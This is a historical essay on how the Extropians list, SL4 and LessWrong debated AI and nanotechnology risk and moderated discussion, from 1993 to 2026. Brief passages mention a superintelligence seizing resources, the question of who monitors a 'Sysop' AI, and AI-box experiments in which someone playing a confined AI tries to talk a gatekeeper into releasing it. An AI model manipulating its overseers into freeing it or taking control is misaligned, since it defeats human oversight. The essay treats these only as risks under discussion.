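On 12 March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) asked in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* to reopen his lapsed exchange with den Otter. He recalled that they had been trading messages of about 30 kilobytes, or some 5,000 words each, and had stopped for no particular reason. He proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would let people do whatever they liked except harm one another. Den Otter had often argued that a mind with any goals must survive to pursue them, and will therefore see other minds as threats. AI risk researchers later developed similar reasoning under the name "instrumental convergence". Yudkowsky answered that if one of the AI's goals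 was to let humans flourish, seizing everything for itself would defeat that goal.

Den Otter asked where this goal would come from, what would happen if the AI changed, and "Who monitors the Sysop?" He asked how the list would react if a government proposed implanting everyone with a chip that stopped them from harming each other. He guessed that most members would be furious, and didn't see why greater intelligence made the same coercion acceptable. He would support a temporary Sysop only if uploading and escape into space had both failed.

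Neither man had persuaded the other by the end of their last known exchange in the thread, on 18 March. Yudkowsky had put den Otter's chances at 30 per cent with AI and 0.1 per cent with a group of a thousand uploads. Asked for his reasons, he explained that the 0.1 per cent assumed only one of the thousand could win, and that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". Den Otter pointed out that the 30 per cent could then be anything, even less than 0.1 per cent. He suggested that anyone determined to build a Sysop should build several and let them vote, like the computers on the Space Shuttle.

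### Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies

That month the well-known computer scientist Bill Joy made a similar warning public in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". Joy was a founder of Sun Microsystems, so nobody could easily accuse him of not understanding machines. Unlike Bostrom or den Otter, he wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous.

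The evidence for how the list responded is indirect. When Yudkowsky reopened his argument with den Otter on 12 March, he quoted den Otter's remark that "a more realistic vision of the future" was entering the mainstream. Den Otter may have had the publicity around Joy in mind, but he didn't name him. Den Otter was the list's most persistent pessimist about AI, and he agreed that advanced technologies would "probably kill us all sooner or later". But he rejected Joy's remedy because he thought stopping progress was impossible and undesirable, since everyone would still die of old age without it.

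ExI responded in 2001, when Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, to defend new technology against its opponents. According to a news report that Hughes quoted, the coalition was to take on "neo-Luddites" from Joy to Greenpeace. The label grouped Joy, a software engineer who feared three particular technologies, with campaigners against genetically modified food. It also made it easy to avoid asking whether he was right about the danger. Nick Szabo had used "Luddism" in the same way in 1993 to describe calls to halt nanotechnology.

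*Extropians By Subject*, the archive's index for August 2000, includes the headings "SOC: Luddite Call to Action" and "Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again". These suggest that the vocabulary was common on the list too, although the people writing under a heading may not have agreed with it. The index also lists "The World in 2050: an essay". Bostrom had written an essay of that name, an imaginary debate about destructive nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech* quotes its closing lines, in which a speaker says that slowing down would make the danger worse and that "the best we can do is to press onward". Yudkowsky made the same argument for building AI quickly.

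Joy's article appeared while experts still knew very little about the physical limits of goo. That same month, Freitas (2000) wrote in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* that nobody had yet attempted a systematic assessment of the risks. The goo debate had instead produced many scenarios and a disputed list of conclusions. In early 2001, list members were still discussing the subject with John Marlow. One of them argued in *Gray Goo discussion* that biotechnology was the bigger risk because living things can already copy themselves, an argument similar to Forste's in 1997.

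### How much the list's norms mattered

The rule against debating the basics seems to have had little effect on these arguments. The welcome message had named socialized medicine as a subject to avoid, but in August 1997 Bostrom suggested a world government and got substantive replies. Den Otter used the basics to support his warning, calling superhuman AI "*bad* tech from the traditional transhuman perspective" because it endangered survival and freedom, which he took to be core tenets. The rule would have applied most clearly to a subscriber who agreed with Joy, but the 1998 rules had already dropped it when Joy made his case in a magazine.

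There is better evidence that libertarian beliefs affected which remedies members took seriously. Wax, Forste and the poster who didn't want a central immune system all brought their distrust of government into the argument, and Bostrom noticed the pattern at the time. Sandberg wrote only a few paragraphs about world government but spent several days on private immune systems, though he had already argued about state control with a friend the year before. Still, members could have been right about governments for practical reasons. Clemmensen's point that a state can't easily find a hidden nanotechnology lab doesn't depend on his politics. Members were also sometimes sceptical of drastic private schemes, as Finney was about evacuating the Earth.

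Den Otter's question about chip implants is a better test, because it changes who is in charge while keeping the coercion the same. Yudkowsky was willing to let a machine police everyone, which he would presumably not have accepted from a government. Libertarianism was only part of his reasoning, since someone who expects a superintelligence within twenty years has little reason to spend that time drafting treaties. In January 2002 he told Hughes that he and his colleagues saw human politics as "a temporary means to a transhuman end".

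This also helps explain how Hughes and Yudkowsky could disagree so completely about the list. Hughes wanted transhumanists to use government to make new technologies safe. A debate that considered government briefly and then spent two weeks on diamond walls could easily have seemed evasive to him. Yudkowsky was asking whether people had believed in the danger, and many had.

Members' habit of answering every point helped these warnings in some ways. Under questioning, Bostrom separated accidents from deliberate attacks, and Yudkowsky admitted that his 30 per cent figure had no basis. But the habit also made the arguments hard to follow. Yudkowsky had to split his reply to Sandberg because of what he called "enormous letters". Sandberg said he didn't have time to do the discussion properly, and planned to spend part of a weekend untangling everyone's assumptions. The subject drifted from what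 people should do about nanotechnology to whether a nuclear explosion would push a city into the goo. Members also treated some arguments as contests. One offshoot of the goo debate had the subject line ["Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0"](#), and by then its participants were joking about which kind of Singularity would be the most fun.

 Sandberg called himself an egalitarian there, but said he had nothing against belonging to the ruling elite.

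Persistence mattered even more in the dispute over AI. Few subscribers probably had time to read a series of 5,000-word messages, and the title "Otter vs. Yudkowsky" made the subject sound like a personal dispute. Readers repelled by den Otter's selfishness could also dismiss his warning, although the two were separate. Bostrom and Brown had doubted that a superintelligence would be kind, but they did not want to become one first. In 2002 Yudkowsky recalled that people with den Otter's every-man-for-himself outlook had found very little agreement, and that groups interested in the Singularity had quickly marginalised them because they showed no interest in group action.

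Political threads competed for readers. The August 2000 index covers 1,633 messages, about 53 a day, and its headings include gun laws, the Democratic convention and a great deal about intellectual property. Yudkowsky had been deleting everything during the gun threads of May 1999, so a warning posted then might not have reached him. He and den Otter may have lost readers to politics, but they were exchanging very long messages again in July, a month after the gun ban.

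Hughes's claim that members "generally" dismissed risks is about how often it happened, so these disputes can't settle it. Yudkowsky chose the goo debate because it supported his position, and long debates are the easiest to find. An unanswered warning leaves only one message, possibly under an unrelated heading, as Peter McCluskey's did in 1993. A proper test would require sampling the archive at random and counting how many warnings received a serious reply, a brief dismissal or no reply.

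The members' attitudes may also have had little to do with the list's norms. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on Ben Goertzel's website, describes how the magazine *Extropy* started the social network that led to the list. The magazine's subjects included life extension, machine intelligence and alternative social systems, so it would have attracted people who already liked these ideas. In August 1997 Hanson suggested that the group was most united by a conviction that the world would be very different within a century or two. Bostrom agreed, but added that members expected technology to be the main cause. In the 2002 poll, only 21 per cent of respondents expected no single breakthrough or shakeup to radically reshape humanity's future.

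People selected in this way would give some warnings an unusually good hearing. Bostrom could ask what to do about self-copying weapons without first persuading most readers that such weapons were worth discussing. The same people would be unlikely to support a halt to research, whatever the rules were. In October 1997, in a message that Bostrom quoted, Max More insisted that libertarianism had never been one of the defining ideas of the Extropian Principles. If he was right, much of the hostility to government remedies came from the members themselves. But the Principles praised spontaneous order, which gave people who disliked governments good reason to join, so it is hard to separate the members' own views from the influence of the Principles.

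In December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 list that he had been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, a harsher description of his old view than the coin flip of July 1999. He said he would have made the mistake even if the Extropians hadn't kept bothering him about it. He blamed his parents and others who had told him, when he was younger, that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He had argued against them for so long that he was already prepared to make the opposite mistake about machines.

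## SL4 and later moderated forums, 2000–2026

SL4, the list where Yudkowsky admitted his mistake about benevolent machines, was running by March 2000. It was one of several small lists that Extropians started for discussing superintelligence without the rest of the Extropians list's traffic. Earlier attempts to change how the Extropians list worked had all depended on ExI, which ran the only server, but by the late 1990s a dissatisfied member could set up a rival forum in an afternoon.

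### Smaller lists before SL4

In September 1998 den Otter wanted people to start preparing for the Singularity by watching AI and nanotechnology closely and by getting rich enough to fund a research centre. Mitchell Porter answered that he had just used OneList, a free hosting service, to create a list about minds, brains and intelligence, with a focus on superintelligence. The exchange survives in den Otter's reply, *Singularity mailing list* (1998).

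The following April, a month after arguing with den Otter about which kind of Singularity to prefer, Yudkowsky announced a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. In its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called the Extropians at their best "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he had heard complaints that members of their list rarely discussed what to do now, that none of the people talking had the resources to do it, and that there were too many bad posts. He wanted a forum that an AI researcher or an "Internet tycoon" with only a slight interest in the Singularity could tolerate.

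He therefore approved every member himself. The standards were openly unfair: he would relax them for "any random millionaire", because Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money. He would summarily remove anyone who couldn't spell, reason or stay on topic, with a "gentle referral to the Extropian mailing list". The charter described the list as unmoderated, meaning only that nobody checked messages before they went out.

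The charter also limited how long an argument could last. A member could post an opinion article, someone could respond, and the author could answer. Anyone who wanted to continue had to move to the Extropians list or post a counter-article of equal quality at least a week after the first. Yudkowsky encouraged bystanders to say who was right when one member accused another of an error in reasoning, so that the person who was right could stop replying without seeming to give in.

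These rules would have saved members a lot of reading, but they left little room for warnings. The charter excluded debate over whether a future was desirable in principle, along with nearly all philosophy and ethics. A member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or post an article about general strategy. Den Otter could therefore have written one article arguing that a seed AI would probably kill everybody, and someone could have answered it. But he asked "Who monitors the Sysop?" only after arguing intermittently with Yudkowsky for a year, and the limit on replies would have ended that argument almost immediately. The charter did allow normal argument about any subject too sensitive to discuss in public, so a warning containing dangerous details might have been discussed more freely than a general one.

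### What the shock levels measured

SL4 took its name from a scale of "shock levels" that Yudkowsky published in 1999. Level 0 covers the technology that an average person lives with. Level 1 includes virtual reality and living to a hundred. Level 2 adds medical immortality, major genetic engineering and space exploration, and level 3 adds nanotechnology, human-level AI and uploading. Level 4 is the Singularity, with minds far beyond human ones and the end of life as people know it.

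According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former member's memoir posted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky had argued that most people can't think coherently about technology too many shock levels above what they already know, and he started SL4 so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. This explains why he kept lower-level subjects out. A thread about how to build a safe superintelligence would make no progress if half the replies came from people still wondering whether machines could think.

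People soon began using the levels to describe what fascinated them. In October 2000, in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant them to measure what a person could "take in stride". Someone at level 2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about minus 3, since pyramids still impressed them. But he thought he should probably revise his document to match the popular meaning.

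People also tended to treat a higher shock level as more correct. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, an essay reposted on LessWrong, offers an explanation of why people usually move up the scale as they learn more. Suppose an ignorant futurist gives molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion each a 20 per cent chance of arriving within a century, while a better-informed one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 per cent. Both expect 0.8 of a technology on average. But if each describes only the most likely future, leaving out anything below 50 per cent, the ignorant futurist predicts no change and the better-informed one predicts molecular manufacturing. The better-informed futurist then seems to be at a higher shock level, although both expect the same amount of change.

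The essay makes an exception for level 4 because it depends on one technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than a combination of many. Some readers objected that the scale had never measured belief. One, a former Singularitarian, was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen. He also said that the people who considered the higher levels more correct were those already there.

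These objections matter because the list used the scale to set its scope. Someone who can consider human extinction calmly will at least listen to an argument that AI may cause it. But if members also treat calm as a sign of being right, they can dismiss a sceptic as too shocked to think, even when his objection is technical.

### Firm control on a small list

In November 2000 ExI tried screening newcomers to the Extropians list, apparently by asking for their physical addresses. The policy was, according to More, a stopgap against people who joined to cause trouble. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure* that screening would kill the list, which he valued mainly as a meeting place for futurists. He thought the list needed moderators "less reluctant to exercise the power that they have", or filtering software that nobody had written yet. He also wanted someone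 to check each new poster's first five messages.

This sounds odd from someone who had personally approved every Singularitarian, but a meeting place needs to admit strangers. A small specialised list can turn them away because they have somewhere else to go.

SL4 gave Yudkowsky the narrow scope he had wanted in 1999, when he proposed banning guns and politics from the Extropians list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which announced the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. He warned that its moderation might also apply to the chat, and that advanced topics were usually preferred on SL4 to "rehashing the basics".

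The Extropians' 1996 welcome message had also discouraged "debating the basics", but there the basics included opposition to socialized medicine. On SL4 they were presumably the facts about superintelligence that a newcomer could look up, which made the limit narrower and easier to defend. Its effect on warnings depended on what the moderator considered settled. A member who thought AI would be safe could seem to be rehashing the basics if the moderator considered the danger settled, and so could a member who warned of danger if the moderator was confident that AI would be safe.

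SL4's website later described the chat room as much less formal than the mailing list and "sometimes newbie-friendly", implying that the list was not. The site warned newcomers that the person answering their questions might have wandered in from another room and think "the Singularity is a kind of fish".

Yudkowsky's break with the Extropians was friendly. ExI lent its chat server for the first SL4 chat in 2002, and in 2004 the two groups' chat rooms still ran on the same machine, with many of the same people in both. Stanton McCandlish had asked in 1993 for a serious list separate from the chatter, and KPJ had proposed in 1999 a common list surrounded by smaller ones with their own rules. Members got roughly this arrangement by starting new lists themselves.

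### Whether AI risk got more room

On 12 March 2000, before *Wired* had put Bill Joy's article on the web, a subscriber called Patrick sent SL4 a Washington Post report about Joy's warning. Joy feared "something like extinction" within two generations. He worried more about rogue individuals than rogue states, because the new technologies would be much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. Bostrom had made a similar argument in 1997, that one fanatic would be enough. When the reporter asked Joy how he would stop it, he said "I'm trailing off here" and had no clear answer.

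One reply came three weeks later from Greg A, the chief executive of Fact Technologies. He suggested using the kind of technology his company was developing to extend "humanity's control of the universe" while keeping its growth slow enough to preserve people's humanity. He recommended a commercial voicemail service as an example of the right sort of automation. His message shows that the list's narrow subject didn't keep out advertising, though a single message can't represent the list.

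The memoir gives a better impression of the discussion as a whole. Its author recalls that the biggest subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as broadly capable as a human mind, and that members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued at length that it would be dangerous and eventually convinced the author, though others were never convinced.

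The author wrote this more than twenty years after joining the Extropians, and the memoir probably treats several years as one period. In July 1999 Yudkowsky was ready to flip a coin on whether superintelligences would be benevolent, so he must have reached the firmer view later. He also owned the forum where he argued for it. People who disagreed with him may have left sooner than people who agreed, and the memoir can't show how many dissenters left.

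In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, another former reader recalled that Rolf Nelson had first posted his deterrence idea on SL4. Nelson wanted to make a hostile AI uncertain whether it was in the real world or in a simulation run by a friendlier AI, which might reward it for sparing humanity. The same reader remembered Justin Corwin's reports on his AI-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI confined to a text channel and tries to talk another into letting it out. Both ideas assume that an AI might be hostile and clever, and on SL4 Nelson and Corwin could discuss what people might do about it without first defending that assumption.

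Opinions of SL4's general quality were much lower. When a LessWrong user mentioned SL4's intolerance of sloppiness and called LessWrong more welcoming, another replied that discussion on SL4 had been "significantly worse". He remembered more bad messages and fewer good contributors. He admitted that this was only an impression, that he hadn't allowed for differences in subject, and that SL4 had been smaller.

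Although SL4 had a reputation for strictness, another former reader complained that it was repetitive and had too little moderation. He was especially frustrated by one regular who kept misunderstanding basic computer science. Limiting topics doesn't stop someone like this, because mistaken messages about AI are still on topic, and keeping out beginners doesn't help if the person has been on the list for years.

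The memoir makes a similar complaint about its author's own side. Many members became convinced that AGI was dangerous but were "all too stupid to help". The author thought they seemed intelligent enough but hadn't learned to think well. In one exchange the author got some basic probability wrong, and remembers that Yudkowsky was frustrated enough to write a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If this is right, focusing the discussion revealed that members hadn't learned to reason well, which might have been harder to notice among threads about guns.

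Activity on SL4 began to decline after a couple of years, according to the memoir, and many members moved to the chat room. In 2011 a subscriber who wanted to close the list calculated that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active. One person in that discussion had posted comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote, instead of SL4. He didn't mind subscribing to a mailing list, but expected many of his readers would.

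Warnings about AI therefore seem to have received more attention on SL4, though from a much smaller audience. It is less clear how much the firm control contributed, because an obscure subject can keep most people away without a moderator. The everything-list, another offshoot of the Extropians list, was for people interested in the theory that all possible universes exist. In a LessWrong discussion of that site's *meta deletion policy*, the list's owner wrote that the list had no explicit moderation policy, although he blocked spam and the occasional completely off-topic post.

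### The Extropians after the move

The main list had meanwhile become extropy-chat. A current member, apparently Adrian Tymes, wrote in the discussion of *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* that the new list was the real successor "in practically every sense". He had posted on both and expected most of the old list's frequent posters to turn up on the new one.

They brought their political quarrels with them. In *Politics of the WTA*, posted to extropy-chat in January 2006, Hughes (2006) defended the World Transhumanist Association against the charge that it was socialist. He cited two membership polls in which between 14 and 17 per cent of members had chosen some kind of socialism, and 22 or 23 per cent some kind of libertarianism. Even if critics counted everybody from American liberals to communists as socialists, he wrote, the total was below 40 per cent. Hughes, a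 member of the Democratic Socialists of America, complained that treating social democrats as communists was "right-wing hyperbole". He had said almost exactly the same about Michael Lorrey's jokes four years earlier.

The polls suggest that Hughes had reached a different audience, since most Extropians who answered the 2002 poll were libertarians or anarchists. People who disliked the old list's politics now had another organisation to join, but this didn't make the two groups more polite to each other.

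### A hundred filters or one ban

Both the early Extropians software and ordinary email programs let readers block people. Years later, LessWrong users argued over whether this had ever worked. One commenter blamed killfiles, or lists of blocked posters, for much of the decline of Usenet, an older network of discussion groups where readers had to do their own filtering. He also said that "determined harassment" had made Nick Szabo stop posting to the Extropians list, and that the filters hadn't helped.

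The commenter didn't say who had harassed Szabo, when or how, and he didn't quote Szabo. The story is still plausible, because a filter would have hidden the attacks only from Szabo, and he could still have seen any that other members quoted.

The commenter's main argument was that killfiles take more effort than voting or banning. In a forum with 100 readers and one spammer, all 100 have to add him to their own killfiles. If ten readers can hide a message by voting it down, the other 90 never have to see it. A moderator can do the same job with a single ban. The larger the forum, the more effort a ban saves, because each additional reader would otherwise have to block the spammer individually.

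A defender of killfiles argued that a button beside each post could add its author to the reader's ignore list, and that pressing it would be no harder than casting a vote. He also wanted collaborative filtering, in which readers use the ratings of people they trust. Eugene Leitl had proposed something similar for the Extropians list in 1999. When the defender asked how LessWrong's software would have protected Szabo, the critic answered that the moderators would have banned the harasser. The defender replied that, in that case, the software itself was no better.

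He had a point, because a mailing list's owner can also ban people, and ExI could do so from the beginning. Szabo's case, if the story is true, is stronger evidence against reluctant moderators than against filters. But the argument about effort still applies, because even if the defender's button takes only one click, every newcomer has to find out whom to click on, and may leave first.

Others in the discussion explained Usenet's decline differently. One thought the main reason was that it wasn't on the web. He had seen the volume of one software mailing list rise tenfold once people could use it through a web forum. Another didn't think anybody could have fixed Usenet without turning it into something its users didn't want. He said they had considered personal killfiles a virtue, because everyone could speak and nobody had to listen. Many early Extropians would have liked that principle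 too.

Voting has drawbacks too. A LessWrong user whose comments often got low scores believed that people voted against him partly out of personal dislike, although he also thought the scores taught people to write better comments. Ten voters can hide an unpopular writer from everybody, whereas a killfile hides him only from the reader who blocked him. A writer with a correct warning that most members find ridiculous would therefore be better off with killfiles.

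### Yudkowsky's case for stronger moderators

In 2009, soon after starting LessWrong, Yudkowsky published "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", which argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool arrives and the discussion gets a little worse. Good writers are then less likely to join, so it gets worse still, and the members with the most to offer eventually leave. Meanwhile, the moderators hesitate to intervene because they don't want to be censors.

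He blamed some of this hesitation on academic ideals. Professors find it easy to praise free speech, he wrote, because they don't notice "how strong are the walls of exclusion that keep the trolls out". Unlike universities, which control who gets in, internet forums let anybody join. He also blamed people's instinct to stop leaders from exercising power, an instinct he had only recently recognised as a danger to online groups.

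Yudkowsky said he supported moderators loudly, even when they were his political enemies, because "they need urging on, not restraining". In his experience, people accused moderators of abuse far more often than moderators committed it. He thought a community whose moderators really were abusive was probably not worth saving. Voting gave ordinary LessWrong readers some of this power, and he urged them to vote against bad comments without agonising over their motives.

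The essay makes a strong case about fools and trolls, but a weaker one about people whom a reasonable moderator mistakes for them. Yudkowsky assumed that such mistakes were rare and that a bad moderator's victims could go elsewhere. This may be good enough for most subjects. But if the banned person was warning of a catastrophe, the mistake also harms readers, who will not learn what that person had noticed. A moderator who bans nobody can also lose the warning, because the people best able to check it may already have left.

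### LessWrong and the lists in 2026

LessWrong gives writers some of this power over their own posts. In February 2018 its team announced new moderation tools and guidelines, and the announcement drew 335 comments. Writers can delete comments on their posts and choose a guideline as severe as "reign of terror", though moderators are less likely to promote a post with such a severe guideline to the front page. One participant in a discussion of the tools warned that a writer could claim to summarise other people's beliefs and then delete their objections.

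This arrangement is closer to competing private law than anything ExI achieved in 1993. Each writer sets the rules for a small part of the site, and readers who dislike them can comment elsewhere. Writers also have something to withhold, which Tim May's one-man protection agency never had. But the site's team can still overrule everyone, as ExI could.

The moderators turned their attention to newcomers in April 2023. Raemon, a team member, wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many recent arrivals seemed "more filtered for 'interest in discussing AI'" than committed to the site's standards of argument. The team expected to tighten those standards and set out clearer principles so that the change would seem fair. In the 1990s, people who wanted to discuss superintelligence had started their own lists to get away from other subjects, but by 2023 the subject was drawing many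 newcomers to the site.

A moderator sorting through the new posts suggested that beginners use the first three sentences or so to say whom the post was for and what it claimed, with their best evidence if possible. The moderators had too many posts to read each one patiently. Peter McCluskey's 1993 warning came in the last paragraph of a message about wages, so it would have failed this test, though the advice might have led him to put it first.

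The argument over bans hasn't ended. LessWrong's *lw moderation* page lists a question from April 2024 about why the moderators had been banning so many people. It also lists Zack M. Davis's 30 May 2026 reply to "Banning Said Achmiz", which takes about 50 minutes to read and has drawn 93 comments.

One critic of the site's moderation rejected the claim that its "hybrid system" offers the benefits of the rule of law. The critic argued that law gives people a predictable environment in which to pursue their own aims, rather than trying to produce the best result in each case. The critic took this from another essay by Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had wanted immediate expulsions with little justification. A moderator who removes whoever makes the discussion worse is trying to produce the best result, so members can't know in advance what is safe. Greg Burch had tried to give the gun offenders some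 of this protection, which took him most of a week.

A member of the LessWrong team has said that he never intends to list allowed or forbidden opinions, and that he wants contradictory ideas to compete freely. As stated, this policy is more open than the Extropians' 1996 rules, which listed opinions that members would eventually ignore. A person can still find it hard to tell whether moderators object to his opinion or to how he defends it, especially when he is its only defender.

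Meanwhile, the old arguments have become easier to read. The searchable copy of the Extropians lists groups its 256,000 messages by similar text as well as by thread and author, so a reader can find a warning about AI even if it appeared under an unrelated subject line. This would make it more practical to count how often such warnings got a serious answer.

Tymes wrote that some recent discussions on the surviving list felt different because a few of the old predictions had begun to come true. Self-improving AI had been a hypothetical, he wrote, but now there were "at least technically qualifying examples" in public. He added that recent politics had become a substantial risk factor in certain scenarios.
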